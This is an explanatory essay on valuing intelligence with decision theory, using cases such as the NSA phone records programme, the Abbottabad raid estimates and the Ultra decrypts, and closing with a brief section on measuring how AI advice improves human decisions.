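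The NSA's phone records programme cost $100 million over four years (Savage, 2020, *N.S.A. Phone Program Cost $100 Million, but Produced Only Two Unique Leads*). The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board counted 15 intelligence reports that cited the records, and only two gave the FBI information it did not already have (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail Records Program*). After one, the FBI vetted a person and decided that no further action was warranted. The other concerned a telephone number that the authorities already knew, and it led to the programme's only significant investigation. The programme therefore cost $50 million for each report with new information.

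Asking whether the FBI already had the information is a good, direct test of whether another source would have sufficed, but it does not settle what the reports were worth. A report that repeats known information can still change a decision if it comes from an independent source, as when a second warning persuades a doubtful official. New information can also be worth nothing, and the information about the person the FBI vetted and dropped may be an example.

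The programme's defenders could also argue that it was a form of insurance. Suppose there were a 5% chance each year of a plot that only these records would expose, and that exposing it would save $1 billion. The programme would then be worth $50 million a year, twice its cost. But there would be an 81% chance that no such plot arose in four years, in which case a review would find that the programme had stopped nothing. A programme can therefore have a good expected value even if its realised value over four years is low.

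The Board's count is still evidence against the insurance argument, because it bears on the 5%. If the FBI learned something new from the records only twice in four years, they were probably not the only route to many plots. The NSA seems to have reached a similar view. It had already suspended the programme in early 2019, after weighing its intelligence value against its cost, legal compliance problems and doubts about the integrity of the data.

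Reviewers had applied two other tests to the larger programme that preceded it. In December 2013 a group appointed by President Obama concluded that the programme was "not essential to preventing attacks", a finding later cited in testimony by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A source can fail that test and still be worth having if it makes an investigation quicker or cheaper. A month later the Board reported that it had found no instance involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. The Board's test is much closer to a test of realised value, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the records.

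### Britain's test of other means

In his Bulk Powers Review of August 2016, David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined four powers that let the intelligence agencies gather or use data in bulk, including data about people not suspected of anything. He and a small team with access to secret material studied about 60 cases from the agencies, together with the intelligence reports behind them. Central to the review was the counterfactual question of whether other means could have achieved the same result.

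Where alternatives existed, he found that they were often slower, less effective, more dangerous or more intrusive. He concluded that the operational case was proven for three of the powers, which covered intercepting communications, acquiring communications data and using large personal datasets. He found a distinct but not yet proven case for the fourth, hacking equipment in bulk. He left Parliament to judge whether the powers were proportionate.

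Anderson could question the agencies' account of each case, which a count of reports does not allow. But the agencies had supplied the cases and had every reason to pick successes. Sixty good examples can establish that a power sometimes achieves what other methods could not, but not how often it does so or what it achieves on average. The Board's 15 reports support a firmer conclusion about frequency because they were a count of the programme's output, not a selection from it.

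His comparison with other means also doesn't measure the size of the benefit. If a slower method would have identified a bomber a week later, the bulk power saved a week of investigators' time if the attack was a month away, but may have saved lives if it was two days away. Both cases would pass the test, although their realised values differ greatly.

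## How do delay, exposure of the source and a reacting opponent change the value?

The standard calculation assumes that the decision can wait for the signal, that acting on the signal does not endanger its source, and that nobody else behaves differently because the decision-maker is better informed. In intelligence work, all three assumptions are often false. An accurate source may not be worth waiting for, and an agency may be right to withhold a report to protect its source, even if acting on the report would have won a battle. A government can even be worse off with intelligence than without it, because others respond to how good they know its intelligence is.

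### The value of waiting

Suppose a commander is considering raiding a house where a wanted man may be living. The raid is worth 100 if the man is there and −60 if he isn't, and not raiding is worth 0. The commander should raid if the probability that the man is there exceeds 60/160, or 37.5%. If the probability is 50%, raiding now has an expected value of 20.

He could instead wait for a source with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, and raid only if it reports that the man is there. That is worth

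0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 60 = 34

But the chance to raid may not last. If there is a 25% risk that it will vanish before the source reports, waiting is worth 25.5. That is still more than 20, and the commander should wait unless the risk is above about 41%.

At a probability of 70%, raiding now is worth 52 and waiting for the same source is worth 52.4. The source adds only 0.4 because a negative report would lower the probability to 36.8%, barely below the threshold. If waiting carries even a 1% risk of losing the opportunity, raiding now is worth more.

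The figure of 25.5 assumes that the commander will know if the opportunity has passed. Suppose instead that the man, if he is there, has a 25% chance of slipping away unnoticed after the source reports. The commander will then sometimes raid an empty house. At even odds, waiting is worth only 18, so the commander should raid at once.

The commander loses nothing by waiting if he would not have raided anyway. Suppose the odds are even, a new independent report arrives each month, and the chance to raid has a 25% risk of vanishing each month, though this time he can see when it has gone. After a positive report he should raid, since a negative second report would only bring the probability back to 50%. After a negative report he should wait for another, because at 20% he would not raid. This plan is worth 27.3, compared with only 20.9 for always waiting for two reports before deciding.

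### The decision on bin Laden's compound

In spring 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to order an attack on a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. The CIA officer leading the hunt put the chance that bin Laden was there as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most others said about 80%, and a few went as low as 30% or 40%. Obama complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

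Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that the decision-maker could have combined the estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% into one number. If 40% and 80% are equally plausible, the probability to act on is 60%, because any other figure would give one of them more weight. The plain average of all four is 69%. They would also give less weight to the lowest estimate, because it came from a team told to be sceptical.

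Obama reportedly settled on about 50/50, which Friedman and Zeckhauser see as a sign that he gave the low estimates too much weight. Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, rejects that reading of Obama's conclusion and points to his later comments. If Obama meant only that nobody knew, he was not giving a probability.

With the invented payoffs from the commander's raid, raiding is better than doing nothing at either 50% or 69%. But another source with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 would add 14 at 50% and only about 1 at 69%. The advisers' disagreement therefore mattered mainly to the decision whether to wait.

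Averaging works only if the advisers have seen the same evidence. In an example from Friedman and Zeckhauser, two analysts both start from a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but each would have given a higher estimate after seeing the other's evidence. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, combining them with Bayes' rule gives 84%. This was less of a problem for Abbottabad because, according to Morell, everyone was looking at the same intelligence.

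US analysts normally attach a "low", "medium" or "high" confidence level to their judgments to reflect the scope and quality of the information behind them. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) note in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define "confidence". Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts instead state an estimate's "responsiveness", which is how far new information might move it within a set period.

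They illustrate it with three invented forecasts for Abbottabad, each starting from 70%. The table adds the value of waiting a month, given the commander's payoffs, and how high the risk of losing the chance could be before waiting was no longer justified.

| Where the estimate may stand in a month | Gain from waiting | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely | 0 | 0 |
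| 0% (a 5% chance), 50% (20%) or 80% (75%) | 3 | 5% |
| 0% (a 15% chance), 70% (50%) or 100% (35%) | 9 | 15% |

In the first forecast, the estimate may change but never falls below 37.5%, so the raid would go ahead regardless and the new information has no value. The third forecast is the most favourable to waiting, whatever the payoffs, because its source is more informative than the others in Blackwell's sense.

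Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that by April 2011 the agencies may have tried almost every way of learning about bin Laden's compound, in which case waiting would have gained little, however uncertain the analysts were. Meanwhile, the risk that bin Laden would discover the surveillance was growing.

Responsiveness can also be used to check whether analysts' estimates are consistent. The average of the possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal today's estimate. An analyst who says 70% but expects to say 80% next month whatever happens should already be saying 80%. A forecast can pass this check and still be wrong, and the check requires someone to estimate how likely each possible piece of future evidence is.

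### When to use a secret source

An intercepted message can be ready in time but too dangerous to use. Suppose acting on it gains 10 but adds 0.2 to the probability of losing a source worth 80. The expected loss is 16, so the agency should act only if the gain is more than 16.

A cover story can change whether the agency should act. If the agency first sends a reconnaissance aircraft that the enemy is sure to notice, the enemy may credit the aircraft with the discovery. If that cuts the added risk to 0.05, the expected loss is 4 and acting is worth 6. The flight is then worth up to 6, even though it provides no new information.

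The figure of 80 depends on how the agency plans to use the source, since a source that it never uses is worth nothing. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, treated the use of cracked codes, spies and double agents as a single problem of when to risk such a resource and when to save it for something more important. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the model to secret ways into an opponent's computers.

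Let g be the gain available this year, u the chance that the source survives the year if the agency uses it, and r the chance that it survives if the agency doesn't. Let w be the weight on next year's gains relative to this year's. The value of the source under the best policy satisfies

V = E[ max( g + wuV, wrV ) ]

so the agency should use the source when g is greater than w(r − u)V.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die that sets each year's stakes between 1 and 6. If w is 0.9, r is 0.8 and u is 0.4, the source is worth 5.77 and the agency should use it on a roll of 3 or more. If the six stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the source is worth 20.3 and the agency should wait for stakes of at least 8, so it holds back half the time instead of a third. Waiting makes more sense when stakes are occasionally very large, or when the source would last a long time if left unused.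 If the source will probably disappear soon anyway, the agency should use it straight away.

The rule requires an estimate of how likely the opponent is to find the source. For software flaws, Axelrod and Iliev cite research finding that others independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws in two web browsers over three years, which suggests that r is close to 1. A government reading a foreign cipher has no comparable data, because it seldom learns what the other side suspects.

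### What were the Ultra decrypts worth?

During the Second World War, the Allies read many German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine and called the resulting intelligence Ultra. It could reveal where German submarines (U-boats) were waiting for merchant ships in the Atlantic. The British Admiralty forbade any operation that might make the Germans suspicious.

In the working paper *Enigma*, Oehlen (2025) estimates that the decrypts saved 421 merchant ships between December 1942 and the end of the war. Oehlen matched 43,272 decrypted messages with daily records of 676 U-boats, then compared U-boats whose position the Allies had just read with others on patrol whose position they had not read that day or in the previous five days. On average, a U-boat sank 0.89 merchant ships per 100 days on patrol. After the Allies read its position, the rate fell by 0.72, or about 80%, for at least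 five days.

The total comes from two calculations:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Revealed positions | 7,443 |
| Days for which each one helped | 6 |
| Sinkings prevented per day | 0.0072 |
| Ships saved by rerouting | 322 |
| Extra U-boat patrol days if decrypts had sunk no U-boats | about 5,200 |
| Sinkings per extra patrol day | 0.019 |
| Ships saved by sinking U-boats | 99 |

U-boats sank 601 merchant ships in that period, so saving 421 reduced losses by about 40%. Replacing those 421 ships would have cost about $16 billion in today's money. The codebreaking cost at least $1.1 billion, excluding American spending.

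Oehlen also found a nearly random source of variation in how quickly the codebreakers worked. The Germans changed the inner settings of the naval Enigma only every second day, so the codebreakers found the key about eight hours faster on even dates, against an average of 30 hours. U-boats hit 23% fewer ships on even dates. In the months when the Allies could not read the cipher, the difference between even and odd dates was similar in absolute size, but losses were much heavier, so it came to only 6% and could easily have been chance. The evidence is therefore suggestive at best.

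The Allies could also locate a U-boat by taking bearings on its radio signals, but the content of the decrypted messages seems to have mattered. Bearings typically located a U-boat only to within an area of about 100 by 100 miles, while most decrypted positions were accurate to a square 11 kilometres across. When the Allies decrypted a message that contained no position, the U-boat's success rate hardly changed, although its transmissions could still have given bearings.

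The figure of 322 may be too high. U-boats revealed their positions on about 10% of patrol days, so many of the six-day periods must overlap. If the revelations were random and a second one within six days did the U-boat no further harm, the count would drop to about 250. But the overlap may also have made the estimated effect of each revelation too small, and correcting that would raise the total again.

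A convoy that avoids one U-boat can run into another, which would make the intelligence look more effective in a comparison of the two U-boats without saving a ship. Oehlen repeated the analysis without the comparison U-boats that were within 500 kilometres of a revealed one and got similar results. This check accounts for nearby U-boats but not for more distant ones that the convoy might meet later.

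The decrypts did much less direct harm to the U-boats. Reading a position reduced a U-boat's chance of surviving the next five days by only 1.1 percentage points, or about one extra sinking for every 90 positions. Oehlen attributes part of the small effect to Allied restraint. German commanders knew exactly how many U-boats they had lost but had only a rough idea of how many merchant ships they should have found, so rerouting a convoy was less likely than sinking a U-boat to reveal the codebreaking.

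Other patterns fit this explanation. The effect on survival was larger in 1944–45, when less of the war remained in which to use the source. It was also larger in American waters than in British ones, and the American officer Kenneth Knowles recalled that the British were more cautious about using the decrypts. But Allied radar and air cover also improved as the war went on, and Oehlen cannot separate their effect from that of a greater willingness to strike.

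Oehlen estimates that about 80 more ships would have survived if the Allies had struck throughout as effectively as they did in 1944–45. This assumes that the Germans would not have noticed. If harder strikes had led them to adopt an unbreakable cipher at the start, the Allies would have lost all the benefit of the decrypts. A 16% chance of that would have cancelled the expected gain. The risk was real, since a change to the Enigma in February 1942 had shut the codebreakers out for ten months.

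Secrecy also made the source harder to value. The Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase* (1953), a US Navy study, explains that wartime analysts received operational data that did not show which results depended on decrypts. When they calculated how many aircraft it took to hunt submarines, they did not know which crews had been told where to look. Their figures probably made searching look easier than it was, so a navy relying on them in a later war without decrypts might have sent too few aircraft.

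Historians have made much larger claims for the codebreaking. According to HistoryNet, David Kahn used shipping figures to estimate that without it, the Mediterranean offensives would have started three months later and the Normandy invasion would have been delayed until 1945. The same article suggests that without the atomic bomb, the war might have lasted until 1947.

Estimates like these depend on how the Allies would have responded to heavier losses. Oehlen notes that they cancelled hundreds of shipbuilding contracts before the war ended, so they could have replaced some of the additional ships lost. If they could have replaced all of them in time, the decrypts were worth little more than the ships, their cargoes and the lives of their crews. If not, the value also includes the months of war avoided, and $16 billion is far too low.

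### When the opponent adapts

An opponent can reduce a source's value without knowing that it exists. In 1941, decrypts of Italian messages helped the British sink the ships supplying Rommel's army in North Africa. A lecture published by King's College London (1992) describes losses rising from 20% to 50% of the ships that sailed. The Germans responded to the losses by sending aircraft and U-boats to the Mediterranean. These neutralised Malta and, according to the lecture, cancelled out the value of the shipping decrypts.

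The same thing could happen to the minister who must decide whether to mobilise. Her source, with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, is worth 1.06 if the chance of attack stays at 10%. Suppose the enemy learns that she now stands down whenever the source is silent and becomes more willing to attack. If q is the new chance of attack, following the source saves her

1.8 − 7.4q

compared with always mobilising. At a 20% chance of attack the saving is only 0.32, and above about 24% it is negative. If she realises this, she will go back to mobilising every time and the source will be worth nothing. If she still believes the chance is 10%, the source will do her harm.

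### When being informed makes everyone worse off

Free information never hurts someone who uses it correctly if her decision involves nobody else, but it can hurt her when other people know she has it.

Suppose two parties know that one of them will soon hold 100 and the other 0, with even odds. They can agree now to pool the money and take 50 each. Let the utility of an amount be its square root, so that both dislike risk. Pooling gives each a utility of √50, or about 7.07. Without pooling, each has an expected utility of half of √100, which is 5.

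Now suppose both know that the first party will learn the outcome before signing. If she learns that she will hold 100, she will refuse to share it. If she offers to sign, the second party can infer that he will hold 100, so he refuses. The pact fails either way, and both return to an expected utility of 5. Although the first party's information was free and perfectly accurate, it hurt both equally. Each would have paid up to 25 out of the pooled 50 to prevent her from learning the outcome.

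The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this effect in a 1971 article on the private and social value of information. Public news does the same damage as private news, because nobody can insure against an outcome everyone already knows. For example, two countries that expect an enemy to attack one of them might agree to defend each other while neither knows which one, but not after one of them acquires a source that can identify the target.

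If the first party can learn the outcome secretly, the second party suspects nothing and signs. The first party then goes through with the pact only when she would otherwise have held 0. Her expected utility rises to 8.54, while his falls to 3.54. She was hurt before because he knew she would be informed. A government can therefore have a reason to hide a good source even when the opponent could not shut it down.

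A standard result in game theory is that extra information cannot hurt the player who receives it in a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. She can still use the strategy she would have used without it, which limits her losses whatever her opponent does. Information can hurt her only if both sides can also gain from something, such as insurance, trade or avoiding a war that neither wants.

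### Deception and decision advantage

An opponent who finds a source can leave it in place and feed it false information. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the enemy controls the minister's source and will keep it silent before any attack, without changing its false-alarm rate. The source's effective hit rate then falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and its value from 1.06 to 0.61. Once the chance of enemy control passes about 47%, she should ignore the source. If the enemy does control it, trusting it completely leaves her 1.18 worse off each time than always mobilising.

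She may not be able to detect this from the source's record. Axelrod's argument for saving a secret resource applies to the enemy's double agents too. An enemy who follows it will let an agent report truthfully for years, earning the top reliability grade, and deceive only when the stakes are high. A hit rate calculated from past cases could therefore be right for routine decisions and badly wrong for the most important one. Axelrod also suggests that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception, presumably because people trust what they can see clearly.

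The intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims defines success in intelligence as giving decision-makers an advantage over their rivals, which she calls decision advantage. A government can gain this advantage by learning more or by making sure its rival learns less.

A simple game shows why breaking the enemy's cipher and securing one's own can be equally valuable. A convoy and a group of U-boats each choose one of two routes, and the convoy loses 10 if they meet. If neither side knows the other's choice, the convoy's expected loss is 5. If the Allies can read the U-boats' orders, it falls to 0, but if only the Germans can read the convoy's orders, it rises to 10. Breaking the enemy's cipher is therefore worth 5, and so is replacing an Allied cipher that the enemy can read. The Allies needed to do both, since according to the Operations Evaluation Group, the Germans read part of the Allied convoy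 code, with some short gaps, until about June 1943.

Miller (2010), in *Homeland Security Intelligence*, applies the idea to domestic security, where firefighters and health officials must judge whether intelligence is useful to them. A colleague told Miller, "What you do doesn't matter until it changes what I do." This is close to the principle behind decision value, which also requires the change to be an improvement.

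Decision advantage is a good standard for the convoy, where whatever one side gains the other loses, but a poor one for the two parties with the pact, where the first party's lead over her rival leaves them both worse off. A government has to know how far its interests conflict with a rival's before it can value a source by the lead it gives over that rival, and the extent of that conflict is often one of the things the government wants to learn from intelligence.

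## Why do intelligence agencies rarely use these models?

In May 1974, Kelly and Peterson reported that officials normally set intelligence budgets by experience and intuition, without formal studies of cost and benefit. Around 2013, Whitlock and Strickland wrote that judgments of what intelligence capabilities were worth had traditionally rested on anecdotes and surveys of experts, with some modelling and simulation. RAND found in 2021 that many Air Force organisations did not regularly assess their airborne collection. In 2025, Riehle wrote that US agencies use feedback forms, annual surveys and briefers who watch a reader's reactions to try to find out whether a product helped anyone.

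None of these writers counted value-of-information models, and a classified model would not appear in their published work. Still, the agencies have long known about the gap. According to Kelly and Peterson, the agencies had made several serious attempts at cost-benefit analysis before 1974. They could work out what collection cost but could not find a good measure of its benefit. Missing inputs partly explain that failure, but agencies and leaders also have reasons not to look for those inputs.

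### Whose decision is it?

The agency that pays for a source rarely makes the decisions that the source informs. Kelly and Peterson's clients managed intelligence resources but had no control over what defence officials did with the results, so the firm modelled those officials' choices as chance events. Agencies also get little feedback from readers. Riehle says that few readers fill in feedback forms, and those who do tend to be the most or the least satisfied. In a 2015 survey of US policy agencies, only 15% of respondents had seen a product from the Office of Naval Intelligence.

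An agency can find out more than this if it tries. From 1955 into the 1960s, the CIA compiled quarterly lists of the estimates that had contributed to national security policy. One entry links an estimate of July 1958, on reactions to a limited US nuclear war in the Far East, to a policy paper dated May 1958. Because the estimate is dated two months after the paper, Riehle infers that the CIA must have briefed the National Security Council from a draft. The lists named decisions, but they could not show whether an estimate had improved one.

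Sometimes the person asking for intelligence knows exactly what it is for but leaves that out of the request. Whitlock and Strickland found that users tend to ask for a quantity of some collection system instead of describing their problem. Once a senior commander has validated a request, headquarters staff hesitate to question it. Before video from drones became common, the written requirements called for large numbers of very short clips. In the war, units often wanted far fewer clips, each much longer. The requirements described what people thought the cameras could do, so nobody could have used them to estimate the video's value. Adding the decision, its deadline and the default choice to the request form would take very little work.

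### Looking like policy

US analytic standards require independence from political considerations, and a model that lists a leader's options and scores the outcomes can look like a breach. But the same standards direct analysts to show that their work is relevant to the reader and to address its implications. Riehle quotes a senior intelligence officer, Brian Holmes, who says analysts are guided to "ethically persuade an audience". Persuading an audience seems to involve analysts in policy more than asking a minister what she would do after each possible report.

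Leaders have their own reasons not to write down their values. Thomas Fingar, a former senior US analyst, complained that Washington recognises only "policy success and intelligence failure". A written record of a leader's probabilities and utilities would make it harder to shift the blame to intelligence. The record could also protect the leader. If a minister stood down when the chance of attack was 2.4%, and the country was then attacked, she could use the record to show that her choice had been reasonable. But the public might not accept that defence so soon after an attack, so she might well prefer to have no record.

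She doesn't have to disclose an exact figure, though. In the mobilisation problem, keep the chance of attack at 10% and the loss from an unprepared attack at 30, and let the cost of mobilising be an unknown c. The source with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 is worth

0.83c − 0.6, if c is between 0.72 and 3

2.4 − 0.17c, if c is between 3 and 14.1

and nothing if c is outside those limits. If the source costs 1 on each occasion, it is worth buying for any c between about 1.9 and 8.2. An analyst can work out that range without knowing what the minister thinks mobilising would cost. She can then compare it with a figure she keeps to herself and answer yes or no.

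The same range can settle some of the disputes over objectives that Smith and colleagues describe. If one official puts c at 2 and another at 8, both should still buy the source. This gets harder when officials dispute several values at once, because a range over five values, for example, is hard to picture.

### Many users and unforeseen needs

Nobody could model every decision that a source serves, but Kelly and Peterson thought this was unnecessary because most of those decisions were minor and made little use of intelligence. A fairly small number of important decisions, taken by senior defence officials, depended on it to some extent. Kelly and Peterson grouped these into six areas, including the effectiveness of existing nuclear forces and military strategy for the Middle East.

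A model that covers only some of a source's uses still gives a minimum for the source's value. One official's use of a report doesn't normally stop another from using it, so its values in separate decisions add up. If the source's value in the decisions an agency can model covers its cost, the agency should buy it. If not, its other uses would have to make up the difference. The medium collection effort for Cyprus cost about six times what it was worth to the evacuation decision, so it needed five or so other uses of the same value. An officer who knew the region could have judged whether that was plausible.

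Estimates of intelligence's value can be added together only if everyone measures value in the same way. Kelly and Peterson warn that a lower-level official may count benefits that his superiors think should not count at all. Whoever sets the budget then has to decide whose values to use. This is a real obstacle, but people who set budgets by intuition make the same choice without stating it.

Agencies also keep much of their coverage for needs that nobody has foreseen, and those needs shift. In a CIA article on strategic forces, Oldham expected the relative value of different types of intelligence to change over the years. But an agency can price such coverage as insurance. Suppose a desk that follows a quiet country costs $2 million a year and would save $100 million in a crisis there. If the agency has no other coverage of that country, the desk is worth keeping when the yearly chance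 of a crisis is above 2%.

In practice the agency would borrow linguists and analysts from elsewhere once the crisis began. If that hurried effort saved $60 million, the standing desk would add only $40 million, and the chance of a crisis would have to exceed 5% to justify the desk. Decker and Baffa (2018), in *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders*, devote a chapter to surging intelligence in an unpredictable world. An agency can count how often countries on its quiet list have produced a crisis, even though it can't predict which will be next. Without such an estimate, it could cite unforeseen needs to justify a budget of any size.

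### Programmes and their friends

Any programme with a large budget acquires supporters in Congress, the executive branch, industry and the armed forces. Whitlock and Strickland, who sold assessments for a living, say that some senior officials objected to being assessed by any method. The officials had reason to fear assessment, since the radar for detecting moving vehicles performed much worse in operations against insurgent leaders than anecdotes had suggested.

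A manager may have good reason to refuse an assessment even if he believes in his programme. Suppose the programme's budget is 100, and he sees a 70% chance that an assessment would raise it to 110 and a 30% chance that it would halve it. His expected budget after an assessment is 92, so he is better off without one. If the budget were halved, the department might gain a great deal by moving the 50 it cut to a better programme, but none of that gain would go to him.

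Officials who divide money among programmes have the opposite incentive. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Pentagon's cost-assessment office sponsored the assessments of 2006 to 2010, and the vice chairman often heard the results in his office on Saturday mornings. Such an official could also treat a refusal to be assessed as a sign that a programme is weak. If she cut unassessed programmes by default, managers of good programmes would have a reason to volunteer. But she would also have to cut unassessed programmes with powerful supporters, and she might not succeed.

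Agencies may resist evaluation for reasons other than fear of what it would show. In 1996 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that the Director of Central Intelligence had refused to give it documents about efforts to make the agencies more responsive to their readers. According to Riehle, he argued that only specific congressional committees had authority over intelligence, an argument that an agency proud of its record could also have made.

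### Doubts about numbers

Analysts told Kelly and Peterson that probabilistic procedures helped them, but few had the quantitative skills to use them without a consultant. Four decades later, Whitlock and Strickland observed that most intelligence officers were still not scientists or engineers, and that some senior ones thought of intelligence as entirely an art. Their distrust of measurement was partly justified, because they had seen bad assessments that only counted reports.

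The evidence for forecasts is better than the sceptics suggest. Riehle cites a study by Mandel and Barnes of Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. Only 5% of the analysts' forecasts were false negatives and 7% were false positives. But only 80% of the forecasts were clear enough to score, and a US review of naval intelligence products classed 45% of the judgments as unclear. Analysts may well be vaguest on the hardest questions. If so, the clear forecasts overstate their accuracy, and a modeller who took hit rates from them would overvalue the source.

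When analysts avoid numbers, their readers still have to use them. The minister should mobilise if the chance of attack is above 6.7%. If an analyst tells her only that an attack is "unlikely", she has to guess whether the analyst means a chance above or below 6.7%.

### Information for show

All the explanations so far assume that organisations gather information in order to decide better. Martha Feldman and James March questioned that assumption in a 1981 article, which is the basis for *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a post on the management blog Eight to Late. They observed organisations collecting irrelevant information, collecting information after they had decided, not using what they collected, and requesting more before looking at what they had. Organisations, they wrote, "ask for reports and do not read them."

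They gave several reasons. The people who gather information often don't use it themselves and may care more about volume than relevance. Decision-makers expect others to judge them in hindsight, so they try to anticipate every outcome and collect more than they can use. People with a position to defend supply slanted information, and their rivals supply more in reply. Above all, gathering information is a sign of competence, and a large file makes a decision look rational even if nobody consulted it.

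If that is right, a value-of-information model leaves out some of what the buyer pays for. A report that changes no decision is worth 0 in the model, but an official who needs to appear thorough may value it highly. A public body should hesitate to count that benefit, because it goes to the official at the taxpayer's expense. The theory also explains why nobody commissions the model. An official who wants reports for his own protection has no use for a calculation showing that most of them are worth nothing.

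But some of this behaviour makes more sense than it appears to. Feldman and March include routine monitoring, which affects a decision only when something needs correcting. Even an uneventful report can be worth having, as the silences of the minister's source were. Collecting information before anyone knows what it is for may be insurance. Neither argument justifies requesting information after the choice is fixed. An agency could look for such requests by comparing the dates of requests and decisions, as the CIA's list for 1958 makes possible. A value-of-information model could itself be for show if an official ordered it after choosing the satellite.

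### What health research has

*Value of information analysis* (Keisler, Chu and colleagues, 2014) reviewed applications of the method in peer-reviewed journals from 1990 to 2011, in fields including health care and environmental science, and found substantial growth. A count of journal articles would miss any classified work, and it may include calculations that officials did not act on.

In health care, the method can help determine whether another trial is worth its cost. In *A Practical Guide to Value of Information Analysis*, Wilson (2015) explains that research funders can use it to rank competing projects by expected return, and that researchers planning a trial can use it to choose the number of patients.

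In an invented example, a health service can adopt a new drug that costs £5,000 more per patient than the old one. There is a 60% chance that the drug gives each patient an extra half-year of healthy life and a 40% chance that it gives nothing. The service values a healthy year at £20,000, so the drug's net value is either +£5,000 or −£5,000 per patient. The expected net value is £1,000 per patient, so without more evidence the service should adopt the drug.

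Suppose a trial would give the right answer 90% of the time, whichever is true. The service would drop the drug after a bad result, so the trial is worth

(0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1) × £5,000 − £1,000 = £1,500

per patient. If 8,000 patients will need treatment after the trial reports, it is worth £12 million, and the service should pay for it if it costs £4 million. Suppose doubling the trial would raise its accuracy to 95% and cost another £4 million. That would add £250 per patient, or £2 million in all, so the smaller trial is the better buy.

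The health service is making the same calculation as the minister, but its task is easier because it knows which decision the trial will inform, measures the benefit in one unit and can check the outcome in later patients. It also helps that one answer applies to 8,000 patients. An environmental agency deciding whether to test polluted soil before cleaning it up is in a similar position, except that it may have to estimate the harm from leaving the soil alone.

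| Choice | Named decision | Common unit | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run another drug trial | Adopt the drug or not | Healthy years, priced in money | Patient records |
| Test polluted soil | Clean up or leave | Clean-up cost and estimated harm | Later monitoring |
| Flag cargo for search | Search or let through | Search cost and value of seizures | Searched cargo only |
| Send a drone to watch a target | Usually known to the commander | Relative priorities | Partial logs |
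| Warn of an invasion | Known to a few officials | Disputed | Very few cases |

The common unit is partly a choice. A health service adopts a figure, such as £20,000 for a year of healthy life, and uses it while people argue about it, because it has to treat different patient groups from the same budget. The Cyprus analysis similarly assigned a value to the danger to waiting civilians. But no convention can supply recorded outcomes from hundreds of invasions.

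### Where agencies could start

According to Riehle, analysts who support police work or tactical operations see the results of what they write more often than other analysts do. Screening has a further advantage because officials make the same decision thousands of times.

Suppose a port handles 100,000 containers a year and 1,000 of them hold smuggled goods. Intelligence flags 2,000 for search, and 600 of those do. The counterfactual is easy to calculate here, unlike in the Iraq case. Searching 2,000 containers at random would have found about 20 with smuggled goods, so the intelligence is responsible for about 580 seizures. If each seizure is worth $10,000, the flags are worth $5.8 million a year to the port.

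The port would not know at first that it had missed 400 containers, because it doesn't open the ones it lets through. Searching 5,000 of the unflagged containers at random would turn up about 20 of the 400. That is enough to estimate that the hit rate is between about 0.5 and 0.7 and to make the comparison above. For something much rarer, such as nuclear material, the same 5,000 searches would probably find nothing, and the port would be in the same position as the minister. Smugglers who learn what attracts a flag will change their habits, so the port would have to repeat the random searches.

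Cost doesn't explain why agencies make so little use of the analysis for large purchases. Kelly and Peterson's whole contract, which covered research, workshops and the first printing of their handbook, cost $442,207. Persuading one commander against the high collection effort for Cyprus would have saved about $1.35 million. In 1974 they saw the time needed to build and test a model as a major barrier, but by about 2013 Whitlock and Strickland could deliver the first results of an assessment in 60 to 90 days with commercial software. Those assessments did not value the decisions, even with thousands of operations to draw on.

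For warnings of war and national estimates, the obstacles are mostly technical. A willing agency with a cooperative minister could calculate the range of values for which a source is worth buying, but it would still have too few cases to check its hit rates. For screening and routine tactical tasking, agencies seem mostly to choose not to use the models. The decisions are known, the cases are plentiful, and agencies could start keeping the missing records, such as the default choice, the cancelled flight and the result of a random search. That choice is rational for a manager who may lose his budget or a leader who may lose an argument, but it is much harder to defend on behalf of the department that pays for the collection.

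## How much do AI outputs improve the decisions of people who use them?

Agencies seldom record what people would have decided without the intelligence they received, but an experimenter can easily collect this information. She asks people questions with known answers, then shows them an AI's advice and asks again. Their first answers are the counterfactual. Experiments on AI advice have often had disappointing results. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Either the AI had little to add or people made poor use of it, and measuring the value of information can distinguish these explanations.

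### What the AI adds

Let H be what a person knows and A the AI's output. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, write v(H) for the value of information of H used as well as possible, v(A) for that of the AI's output, and v(A, H) for that of the two together. The AI's marginal value is

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

A benchmark that tests the AI alone reflects v(A), but an agency deciding whether to give the AI to its analysts needs to know v(A | H).

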